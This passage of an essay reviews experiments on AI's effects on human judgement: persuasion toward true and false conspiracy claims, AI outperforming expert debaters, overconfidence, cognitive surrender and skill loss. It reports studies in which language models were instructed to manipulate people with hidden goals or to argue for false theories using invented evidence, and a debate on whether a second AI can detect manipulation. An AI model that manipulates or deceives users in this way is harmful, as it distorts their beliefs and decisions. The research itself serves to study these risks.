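However, people don't always prefer an AI that takes their side. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), participants chose a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and talked to an LLM that argued either for it or against it. In the first two of four experiments, people rated the AI that argued for the theory as more informative and collaborative, and thought its arguments were better. When the researchers pooled all four experiments, counting only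 conversations in which the AI had argued as instructed, the AI that argued against the theory got slightly higher ratings. These participants had no firm opinion for the AI to flatter, so the result is only indirect evidence about sycophancy.

### Persuasion that works equally well for false claims

Those four experiments, with 3,996 Americans, are more informative about whether people can tell good arguments from bad. The first used a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards. Belief in a theory fell by 12.1 points on average when the model argued against it, and rose by 13.6 points when the model argued for it. Nine in ten of the theories were false, so people moved about as far towards a false belief as away from one. The results were much the same with the standard version of GPT-4o.

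The conspiracy believers discussed earlier may therefore have become more accurate only because the researchers had told the AI to argue for the accurate side. In the 2026 experiments, people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in both directions. In terms of the small model, trust made them accept more advice, both right and wrong, rather than discriminate between the two.

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues did find that the truth had some advantages. The AI moved 16% of people by at least 40 points when it argued against a theory, but only 7% when it argued for one. In the fourth experiment, people wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation. Arguing against a theory cut the share who would post in its favour by about 24 percentage points, but arguing for it raised that share by at most 9 points with any of the four models tested. People seem to be more careful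 about what they say in public than about what they come to believe.

AI can now also change people's attitudes more than skilled human persuaders can. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, had 6,923 people in the UK chat in writing with an AI or a person, without telling them which. In three of the four experiments, the persuader had to defend a policy. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had researched the issues and could win up to £1,000. On a 100-point scale, the AI changed people's attitudes by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Among people who had opposed the policy at first, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the different groups of human persuaders.

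The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the debaters did after coaching. Conversations with more factual claims changed more minds, and inaccurate claims were about as strongly linked to persuasion as accurate ones. People could barely tell when they were reading falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had a correlation of 0.05 with people's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up.

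Hackenburg and colleagues offer several possible reasons why more claims persuade more people. Each claim may add a little, or a longer list may be more likely to include one that a particular person finds convincing. In either case, people could still be weighing what they read, even if badly. But people may also take a long list as a sign of a strong case, and then they needn't assess any of the claims.

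When the researchers surveyed people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their attitudes had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. In the conspiracy dialogues, by contrast, belief hadn't recovered after two months, though the topics and the delays differ too. Opinions on policy may drift back as people hear the other side again, whereas someone who has learned of a specific mistake in the evidence for a conspiracy theory may remember it.

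These results show that AI can shift the views of people who disagree with it, but nobody has shown that it can persuade users who brush off a correction and leave the conversation. Everyone in the experiments had signed up to talk, and many came back for several sessions. Hackenburg and colleagues note that people who would not opt in might respond differently.

### Reasons and manipulation

If an AI could change such a user's mind, its designer would have to decide how long it should keep trying. Stopping when the accountant refuses would leave her as she was, but continuing until she gives in might change her decision without improving her judgement. The next AI could then change her mind back just as easily. The designer could avoid both outcomes only by having the AI persuade her with reasons that she assesses for herself, which requires a way to tell this kind of persuasion from manipulation.

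*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) distinguishes rational persuasion from manipulation by the process used. In *rational persuasion*, the persuader is open about the goal and offers relevant facts and sound reasons, and the other person accepts the conclusion only if the evidence survives their scrutiny. *Manipulation* bypasses or weakens a person's ability to reason, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting information. On this definition, manipulating the accountant into staying at the firm would wrong her even if staying was the better choice.

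Researchers at Google DeepMind tested the company's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Each participant considered a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. Some talked to a model that had a hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear or false urgency. Others talked to a model that had a hidden goal but no such instructions, and was told not to deceive them. A third group read cards with one-sided information.

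In the conversations about policy, 30.3% of the first model's replies contained at least one manipulative technique, compared with 8.8% of the second model's. Yet on most measures the first model was no better at changing people's beliefs or behaviour. Appeals to fear and guilt were correlated with less change, and disparaging other groups with more, though these are only correlations. Researchers therefore can't tell whether an AI is manipulating people just by measuring how often it changes their minds. Counting manipulative techniques isn't enough either, because Akbulut and colleagues' definition of rational persuasion requires openness, and neither model met it because both had hidden goals.

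The definition also depends on how well the person scrutinises arguments. If the accountant is bad at spotting weak arguments, a weak one will survive her scrutiny, and an AI that believes it could persuade her with it. By the definition, the AI would not have manipulated her, but she would be no wiser. The bootstrapping problem therefore remains, since she needs some judgement before the AI can correct her errors.

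Another approach is to require the AI to tell the truth. When Costello, Pelrine and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, its ability to promote conspiracy theories fell by about two thirds. It raised belief by 4.6 points when it argued for a theory, but lowered it by 11.0 when it argued against one. The difference arose partly because the model sometimes stopped defending a theory after it began setting out the facts. One newer model, GPT-5.2, argued against the theories in most conversations even though it was told to support them and allowed to invent evidence. Other recent models mostly followed these instructions.

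A persuader can mislead people using only true statements, by choosing which facts to include and leaving out their context. The accountant's LLM could truthfully tell her that her manager missed her last two reviews, that a colleague left in May and that firms nearby are hiring. If it left out that her manager was in hospital when he missed the reviews, a fact-checker would still find no errors in what it said.

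A second AI could watch for this kind of selection. In another online exchange, one writer on AI safety argued that this should work if the second AI is as capable as the first, because recognising a manipulative message takes about as much skill as designing one. The second AI could then explain the error before the user read the message. The other writer doubted that this would protect people in conversations about what is right, because a manipulator could send only messages that a sincere person might send, choosing each one because it led towards the desired conclusion. The first writer replied that a capable defending AI would notice the errors piling up in one direction. But to count them as errors, the defending AI needs some idea of where honest reflection would have led, and the first writer accepted that the defence could fail where working this out depends on things that other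 people know and the AI doesn't.

Designers may find it easier to test whether a method of persuasion works less well when the conclusion is false, which doesn't require a definition of manipulation. They can have the AI argue both sides of questions with known answers and compare how much people's beliefs change. When GPT-4o was free to lie, its dialogues were, on average, no less persuasive for false conclusions than for true ones. It did much better on this test when instructed to be accurate. Even if a method passed, the test wouldn't show whether true conclusions were more persuasive because of the AI or because of the people it talked to.

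Suppose an LLM persuades the accountant not to resign by giving her 37 reasons in 15 minutes. If 37 reasons to resign would have persuaded her just as easily, she has made a better decision only because the LLM happened to argue for the better side. But she may have been unmoved by most of the reasons and persuaded by the one about her savings, because she could check it against her bank balance. After the next quarrel, she might check her balance before she asks the LLM.

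## Whether better answers leave better judgement behind

If the accountant checks her bank balance after the next quarrel, before asking an LLM anything, she has learned a useful habit from her last conversation. The hopeful half of the argument is that, above the threshold, each correction should make the next one easier, but this can happen only if people keep something from each correction.

Researchers have measured how accurate people are while they use an AI, how well they know their own accuracy, and how accurate they are once the AI is gone. One of these can improve while the others get worse. Suppose the accountant predicts whether each of her 20 clients will pay on time, and usually gets 12 right. With an LLM she gets 15 right and believes she got 18. A month later, without it, she gets 11. Her employer, who sees only the 15 correct predictions, would conclude that her judgement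 had improved.

### How well people think they did

In *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) had 246 people use ChatGPT to solve 20 logic problems from the admission test for American law schools. The participants solved 12.98 problems on average, compared with 9.45 for an earlier sample of 3,543 people who worked on the same problems without help. But the ChatGPT users estimated, on average, that they had solved 16.5. The researchers had promised them extra pay for accurate estimates, according to Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*.

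The participants also guessed how ChatGPT would have done alone. They thought it would solve nearly 18 problems, but it averaged 13.65 over 100 runs. They overestimated the AI's score by about four problems and their own score with its help by about three and a half. Aalto University reports that people rarely sent more than one prompt per question, and many pasted in the problem and accepted the answer. The two mistakes are probably connected, because people who work this way have to estimate the AI's score to estimate their own.

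A current model would probably solve nearly all of these problems, so the same guess of 16.5 might now be too low. It would be more worrying if people couldn't tell which of their answers were wrong. On a scale from 0 to 100, their average confidence was 82 when right and 77 when wrong. For a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, a typical participant would have been more confident of the right one only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

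People who claimed more technical understanding of AI overestimated their scores by more. The correlation was 0.21, so technical understanding accounts for about 4% of the variation in the errors in their estimates. The other two parts of the AI literacy scale had no clear relation to these errors. Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, therefore goes too far in saying in the university's announcement that "higher AI literacy brings more overconfidence".

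The study also bears on premise 4, that recognising good advice takes the same judgement the advice is meant to supply. A similar idea was first used to explain the *Dunning–Kruger effect*, the finding that people who do worst on a task overestimate themselves most. As Koch (2026) recounts in *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, a review of research on AI and self-assessment, the explanation was that people need the same skills to do well as to recognise good work. Among people who used ChatGPT, the weakest scorers still overestimated themselves more than the strongest. But in Fernandes and colleagues' statistical model, this difference came from overconfidence that everyone shared, and no longer from weak scorers being worse judges of their own work.

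The first study had no unaided group of its own, so some of the gain in scores may reflect differences between its participants and the earlier sample. It also can't show how much of the overconfidence came from the AI, since people overrate themselves without AI too. A second study of 452 people, some of whom worked without AI, replicated the findings. Both studies appeared in *Computers in Human Behavior* in October 2025. But researchers have to control when the AI is right to separate the effects of right and wrong advice.

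### Cognitive surrender

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) did this in three experiments with 1,372 people. They looked for what they call *cognitive surrender*, in which a person adopts an AI's answer with hardly any scrutiny instead of working one out. They distinguish it from using a calculator for one step of a problem while still thinking about the rest.

Participants answered seven questions from a version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which each question has a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known question of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people's first thought is that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. A chat window with GPT-4o appeared beside each question, and participants could use or ignore it. Hidden instructions made the model give either the right answer or the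 tempting one, chosen at random, and explain it briefly.

In the first experiment, with 359 people, those who had the chat window used it for just over half of the questions. When they used it, they followed 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. The table shows the share of questions people answered correctly in that experiment and in the third, where some participants had extra reasons to be careful.

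| Experiment | No AI | AI available and right | AI available and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 46% | 71% | 32% |
| Third, no pay for accuracy or feedback | 42% | 69% | 31% |
| Third, with pay for accuracy and feedback | 64% | 81% | 46% |

The gap between the last two columns of the first row is large by psychologists' usual standards (Cohen's *h* of 0.81, against a threshold of 0.8). Across all three experiments, the odds of a right answer were 16 times as high when the AI was right as when it was wrong.

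The 80% figure exaggerates how easily people gave in to the AI, because many of them would have given the same wrong answer anyway. The fall in correct answers from 46% to 32% is a better measure of the harm. People who received wrong advice got about a third fewer answers right than they would have alone.

Yet access to this very unreliable AI helped on average. With the AI right half the time, people in the first experiment got about 51% of the questions right, compared with 46% without it. If they had responded the same way to a more or less accurate AI, it would have helped them as long as it was right more than about 36% of the time. Shaw and Nave say that surrender isn't always irrational.

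People's sense of their own accuracy suffered more. Their average confidence was 65% without the AI and 77% with it, but their accuracy was only about 5 points higher with it. People who happened to receive more wrong answers were not significantly less confident. If the accountant is just as confident when she gets worse advice, her confidence gives her no reason to look for a mistake.

In the second experiment, a limit of 30 seconds per question made people less accurate with and without AI, but didn't make them clearly better or worse at telling right advice from wrong. The third experiment had more encouraging results. About half of its 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery ticket for each right answer, and learned after every question whether they had been right. They rejected 42% of the wrong advice, compared with 20% in the other group, and still followed 92% of the right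 advice. They were about 1.6 times as likely to follow right advice as wrong advice, compared with 1.1 times for the other group.

People can therefore be more discerning than they usually bother to be. The experiment can't show whether the money or the feedback made the difference, and it didn't test whether people stayed more careful once both were gone. The more careful participants also gained nothing overall from the AI. They got 64% right without it and averaged 63% with it, because they now did so well alone that advice that was wrong half the time could help them little.

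### The disappearance of "I don't know"

Knowing the limits of one's knowledge is part of wisdom, and sometimes the right response to a question is to leave it unanswered. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments on this with 3,132 people. Participants were given six hard questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers chose details that people seldom write about, so the model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, was nearly always wrong.

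In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while those who could ask the AI declined 6%. In a repeat with wrong answers prepared in advance, the rates were 44% and 3%. Next, the researchers also asked people how confident they were. Some participants earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and neither gained nor lost money for declining.

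| Group | Declined to answer | Answered correctly | Average confidence (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no money at stake | 17% | 28% | 30 |
| AI, no money at stake | 1% | 10% | 76 |
| No AI, money at stake | 21% | 33% | 38 |
| AI, money at stake | 2% | 17% | 74 |

Without AI, people's average confidence was close to the share of questions they got right. With AI, they were far more confident and far less accurate. The figures also imply that both groups with money at stake lost money on average, the group with AI much more, so both would have done better to decline every question.

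In case people had forgotten about the money, the researchers reminded them before each question in another experiment, and this helped a little. People with AI and money at stake now declined 8% of the questions, while people without AI declined 41%. When the AI's answer appeared without anyone asking for it, the figures were 7% and 39%. Marcoccia and colleagues had expected AI to weaken the effect of money on people's willingness to decline, but they found a similar small effect with or without AI.

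They argue that following the advice can't have been sensible delegation because the advice was usually wrong, but participants didn't know that. If someone's LLM has been right about three quarters of the time on questions like these, she should be about 75% confident in its next answer. Newer models were often right about these films, though they failed on the hardest question. The experiments are therefore weak evidence that people with an ordinary AI answer too many questions.

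But they do show that one plausible reply was enough to stop people considering whether they knew enough, even people who would lose money by trusting it. This matters more on questions that have no answer to look up. When the accountant asks what she owes her junior colleagues, "I don't know yet" may be the wisest conclusion for a week or two, but an LLM will usually give her an answer that sounds more finished.

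### What confidence does to the next correction

The accountant has to keep suspecting that she might be wrong if corrections are to accumulate. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch, 2025) tested how advice affects this suspicion, using a task closer to her problem than a logic test. People planned four events, including a camping trip and a retreat for colleagues. The advice came from GPT-4, but the researchers had removed one important step from each plan.

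In the first of two studies, 200 people chose whether to see the advice, and those who were less confident in themselves asked for it more often. In the second, the researchers decided at random which of 300 people would see it. Seeing it made people more confident in the AI and also in themselves. Those who relied on the advice wrote more detailed plans but tended to leave out the step that the AI had left out. (People chose how much to rely on it, so the less careful ones may have relied on it most.)

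Together these results suggest that correction could undermine itself, because a person who doubts herself asks for advice, becomes more confident because she got it, and then has less reason to ask next time. Consistent with this, an experiment by He and colleagues with 249 people, which Koch describes, found that people who overestimated their own competence tended to reject AI advice they should have accepted. However, advice also raised people's confidence in the AI, which would make them ask more often. Nobody followed the participants long enough to see which effect was stronger.

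Koch reports a randomised experiment by Li and colleagues in which people's confidence in their own judgements moved towards the confidence the AI expressed, and stayed there after they stopped using it. Feedback on their answers reduced this effect but did not eliminate it. People may therefore keep some of an AI's confidence without becoming more accurate themselves.

How an AI explains itself can make this better or worse. In an experiment by Steyvers and colleagues with 301 people, longer explanations made people more confident in an AI's answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Von Zahn and colleagues found that explanations that make clear where the AI's reasoning differs from a person's own can improve that person's metacognition and their decisions about what to delegate. A short reply such as "you assumed he missed the reviews on purpose" could therefore do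 more for the accountant's judgement than a long one about her career.

### What remains without the AI

The most direct way to test whether people keep a gain is to take the AI away. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues did this in a field experiment with 994 high-school mathematics students. Some practised with a chatbot that would answer anything. Others used a guarded tutor, designed to protect learning by making them work through the reasoning instead of giving them solutions. Both tools ran on GPT-4. A control group practised without AI. All three groups then took exams without AI.

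Koch reports that during practice, students with the open chatbot scored 48% higher than the control group, and students with the guarded tutor scored 127% higher. In the exams, those who had used the open chatbot scored 17% lower than the control group, a loss that the guarded tutor largely prevented. If the control group had solved 30 problems out of 100 both in practice and in the exam, the open chatbot's users would have solved about 44 in practice and 25 in the exam, and the tutor's users about 68 and roughly 30.

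The guarded tutor more than doubled students' practice scores, but it left them about as good at mathematics as ordinary practice would have. Maier and colleagues point out in their survey of this research that the students with the open chatbot didn't notice they had learned less. Those students would have had no reason to study differently the following week.

Other trials have found gains. According to the same survey, students who used an AI tutor built on good teaching practice learned more than students in an active-learning class. In mathematics, students learned about as much from hints written by AI as from hints written by human tutors. People also learned more from an AI that explained its answers and took questions than from the answers alone. The studies of the tutor and the hints compared AI with decent teaching, which is a higher standard than no help.

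A meta-analysis of programming studies found that generative AI made people more productive while they used it but had no significant effect on what they learned. In another study, access to an LLM made no difference to understanding on average, but people who had the model produce solutions understood less, while those who asked it for explanations understood more. The second group may just have been keener to learn. In the experiment on fraction practice by Maier and colleagues, practising with only the assistant also had no significant effect on unaided scores.

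Losses also appear outside schools. Maier and colleagues cite a study of experienced endoscopists, doctors who look for growths in the bowel with a camera. After months of working with AI, the doctors found fewer precancerous growths when they worked without it. Another study found that people who had used an LLM for creative tasks were less creative afterwards on their own. The experiments on persistence mentioned at the outset found a similar loss.

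Most of this pattern makes sense if people improve at whatever they do. Students who write out each step get better at the steps, while those who read finished solutions mainly practise reading. Psychologists call an obstacle that slows practice but improves later performance a *desirable difficulty*. A good tutor keeps these difficulties and removes other obstacles.

A mathematics teacher knows which difficulty to leave to a student, but it's harder to say which part of the accountant's thinking an LLM should leave to her. If the LLM withholds its opinion on whether she should resign, she gets practice at weighing reasons. But her weakness may be that she never lists any reasons for staying, and if the LLM lists them for her, she misses the practice she needs.

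But she may also have more to gain than the students did. The control group in the mathematics experiment practised problems with a teacher, whereas the accountant, without an LLM, might have handed in her notice without thinking it over. Students who learned only as much with an AI as they would from ordinary practice would have done no better than the control group. But even if an AI helped the accountant no more than an hour of honest reflection, she could still end up better off than she would have been without it.

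### Short experiments on questions with answers

A sceptic could reply that very little of this evidence is about what AI does to people over time. Participants in the first study by Fernandes and colleagues spent an average of 42 minutes on it. The evidence for cognitive surrender comes from seven short questions, and the evidence for the sharp drop in "I don't know" answers comes from six.

The objection is fair, but the results could be wrong in either direction. With more time, people might learn when to doubt an AI. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a washing machine that always underestimates how long a cycle will take. Its owner soon learns to add some minutes, because she sees when the machine stops. The participants who learned after each question whether they had been right were in a similar position, and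 they became better at rejecting wrong advice.

People rarely get such feedback on an LLM's answers, though, and seldom look for it. Lack and colleagues cite a finding that fewer than 1% of people who see Google's AI summary click a link to check it. Without feedback, more time may only give people more practice at accepting what they read. The two longest studies here followed the students over a school term and the endoscopists over several months. Both found losses in unaided skill, but two studies of specialised skills aren't enough to show what happens in general.

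The research as a whole is also new. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (Žnidarič, Štrumbelj and Machidon, 2026) collected 584 empirical papers, of which only 21 were about AI. Most of those relied heavily on self-reports, which are unreliable when people's self-knowledge has suffered. The review set out to find harms, so it can't show whether they outweigh the benefits.

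Further research may find that some of the losses blamed on AI are smaller than reported, as happened with smartphones. Some researchers once claimed that a phone lying on the desk, even unused, could impair memory. Žnidarič and colleagues note that newer meta-analyses put this effect close to zero and attribute the earlier findings to *publication bias*, the tendency of journals to print striking results and leave out dull ones. The AI results from Bastani's experiment and the three experiments on cognitive surrender are less likely to disappear, because the samples were large and the effects were big or consistent.

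A more serious objection is that almost none of these studies measured wisdom. Logic problems, fractions and film trivia all have right answers, and a person can be excellent at them and still make poor decisions in her own life. The event plans come closer, but the researchers judged them by whether they contained a particular step. The conspiracy dialogues perhaps come closest to testing lasting judgement, since the changes in belief held for two months and sometimes affected how people judged a later event.

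A proper test would take people with recurring problems, such as quarrels at work, and give half of them an AI to talk to for several months. Everyone would then face a new quarrel without it. Raters who didn't know who had used the AI could check whether each person described the other side fairly, considered more than one way things might go, and recognised what they didn't know. Psychologists count these strategies as part of wisdom, and raters can look for them without agreeing on the best decision. None of the trials described here did anything like this, so whether AI makes people wiser or more foolish over time remains untested.

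### A person who always has an AI

Someone might accept all of this and still ask why it matters how people do without an AI. Most adults can't do long division quickly, but they manage well because they carry a calculator. If the accountant will always have an LLM, a test without one measures how she does in a situation she will never be in.

This is right about many skills. Maier and colleagues note that handing over work can free people's attention and even help them remember new material. Nobody needs to regret losing a skill like adding up columns of figures if they only used it to get the total.

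But whenever she uses the AI, she also uses her ability to judge it. In the small model of taking advice, suppose she is right 55% of the time alone and has an AI that is right 80% of the time. If she accepts three quarters of its right corrections and a quarter of its wrong ones, she ends up right about 79% of the time. Suppose that ten years later her AI is right 90% of the time, but she has stopped thinking about its answers and accepts half of its corrections at random. She is now right only about 73% of the time, even though the AI is better.

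Her obvious remedy is to accept everything the AI says, which would make her right 90% of the time. So the objection succeeds when the questions are fully stated and the AI is much better than she is at answering them.

It fails when the answer depends on what she tells the AI. Suppose the AI is right 90% of the time when she mentions everything relevant and 60% of the time when she leaves something out. If she leaves something out half the time, she will be right 75% of the time by copying its answers. If she has lost the habit of asking herself what matters and leaves something out nine times in ten, she will be right only 63% of the time. A better model could ask her more questions, but it can't ask about a quarrel if nothing she has said suggests there was one.

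Lack and colleagues think deferring to an AI is reasonable if the user understands what it can and can't do. Their example is a researcher who has an AI summarise articles she has already chosen. She can rely on it for a draft if she checks the draft against the originals and knows that the AI doesn't verify the articles or identify missing ones. To use it well, she has to be able to do part of the work herself, such as recognising that an important article is missing.

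It is still unclear how much unaided skill a person needs to catch an AI's mistakes. Checking an answer is often easier than finding it, so the accountant might still be able to catch mistakes long after she has lost the ability to do the work. Or she might lose both abilities, as a student who no longer practises fractions may stop noticing when an answer is absurd. Researchers could find out by having people work with an AI for some months and then giving them one that is sometimes wrong. If they caught as many of its mistakes as people who had worked alone, their worse performance without AI would matter much less. Most trials of retained skill instead take the AI away, which tests independence well but only indirectly tests how well someone will use an AI she keeps.

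People may also not consult an AI they have at hand. In the accountant's next review, her manager might criticise her work in front of a colleague and ask whether she still wants to be there. Her phone is in her bag, but she has only a few seconds to reply. She could ask to answer tomorrow and consult the LLM that evening, but she has to think of asking for more time herself.
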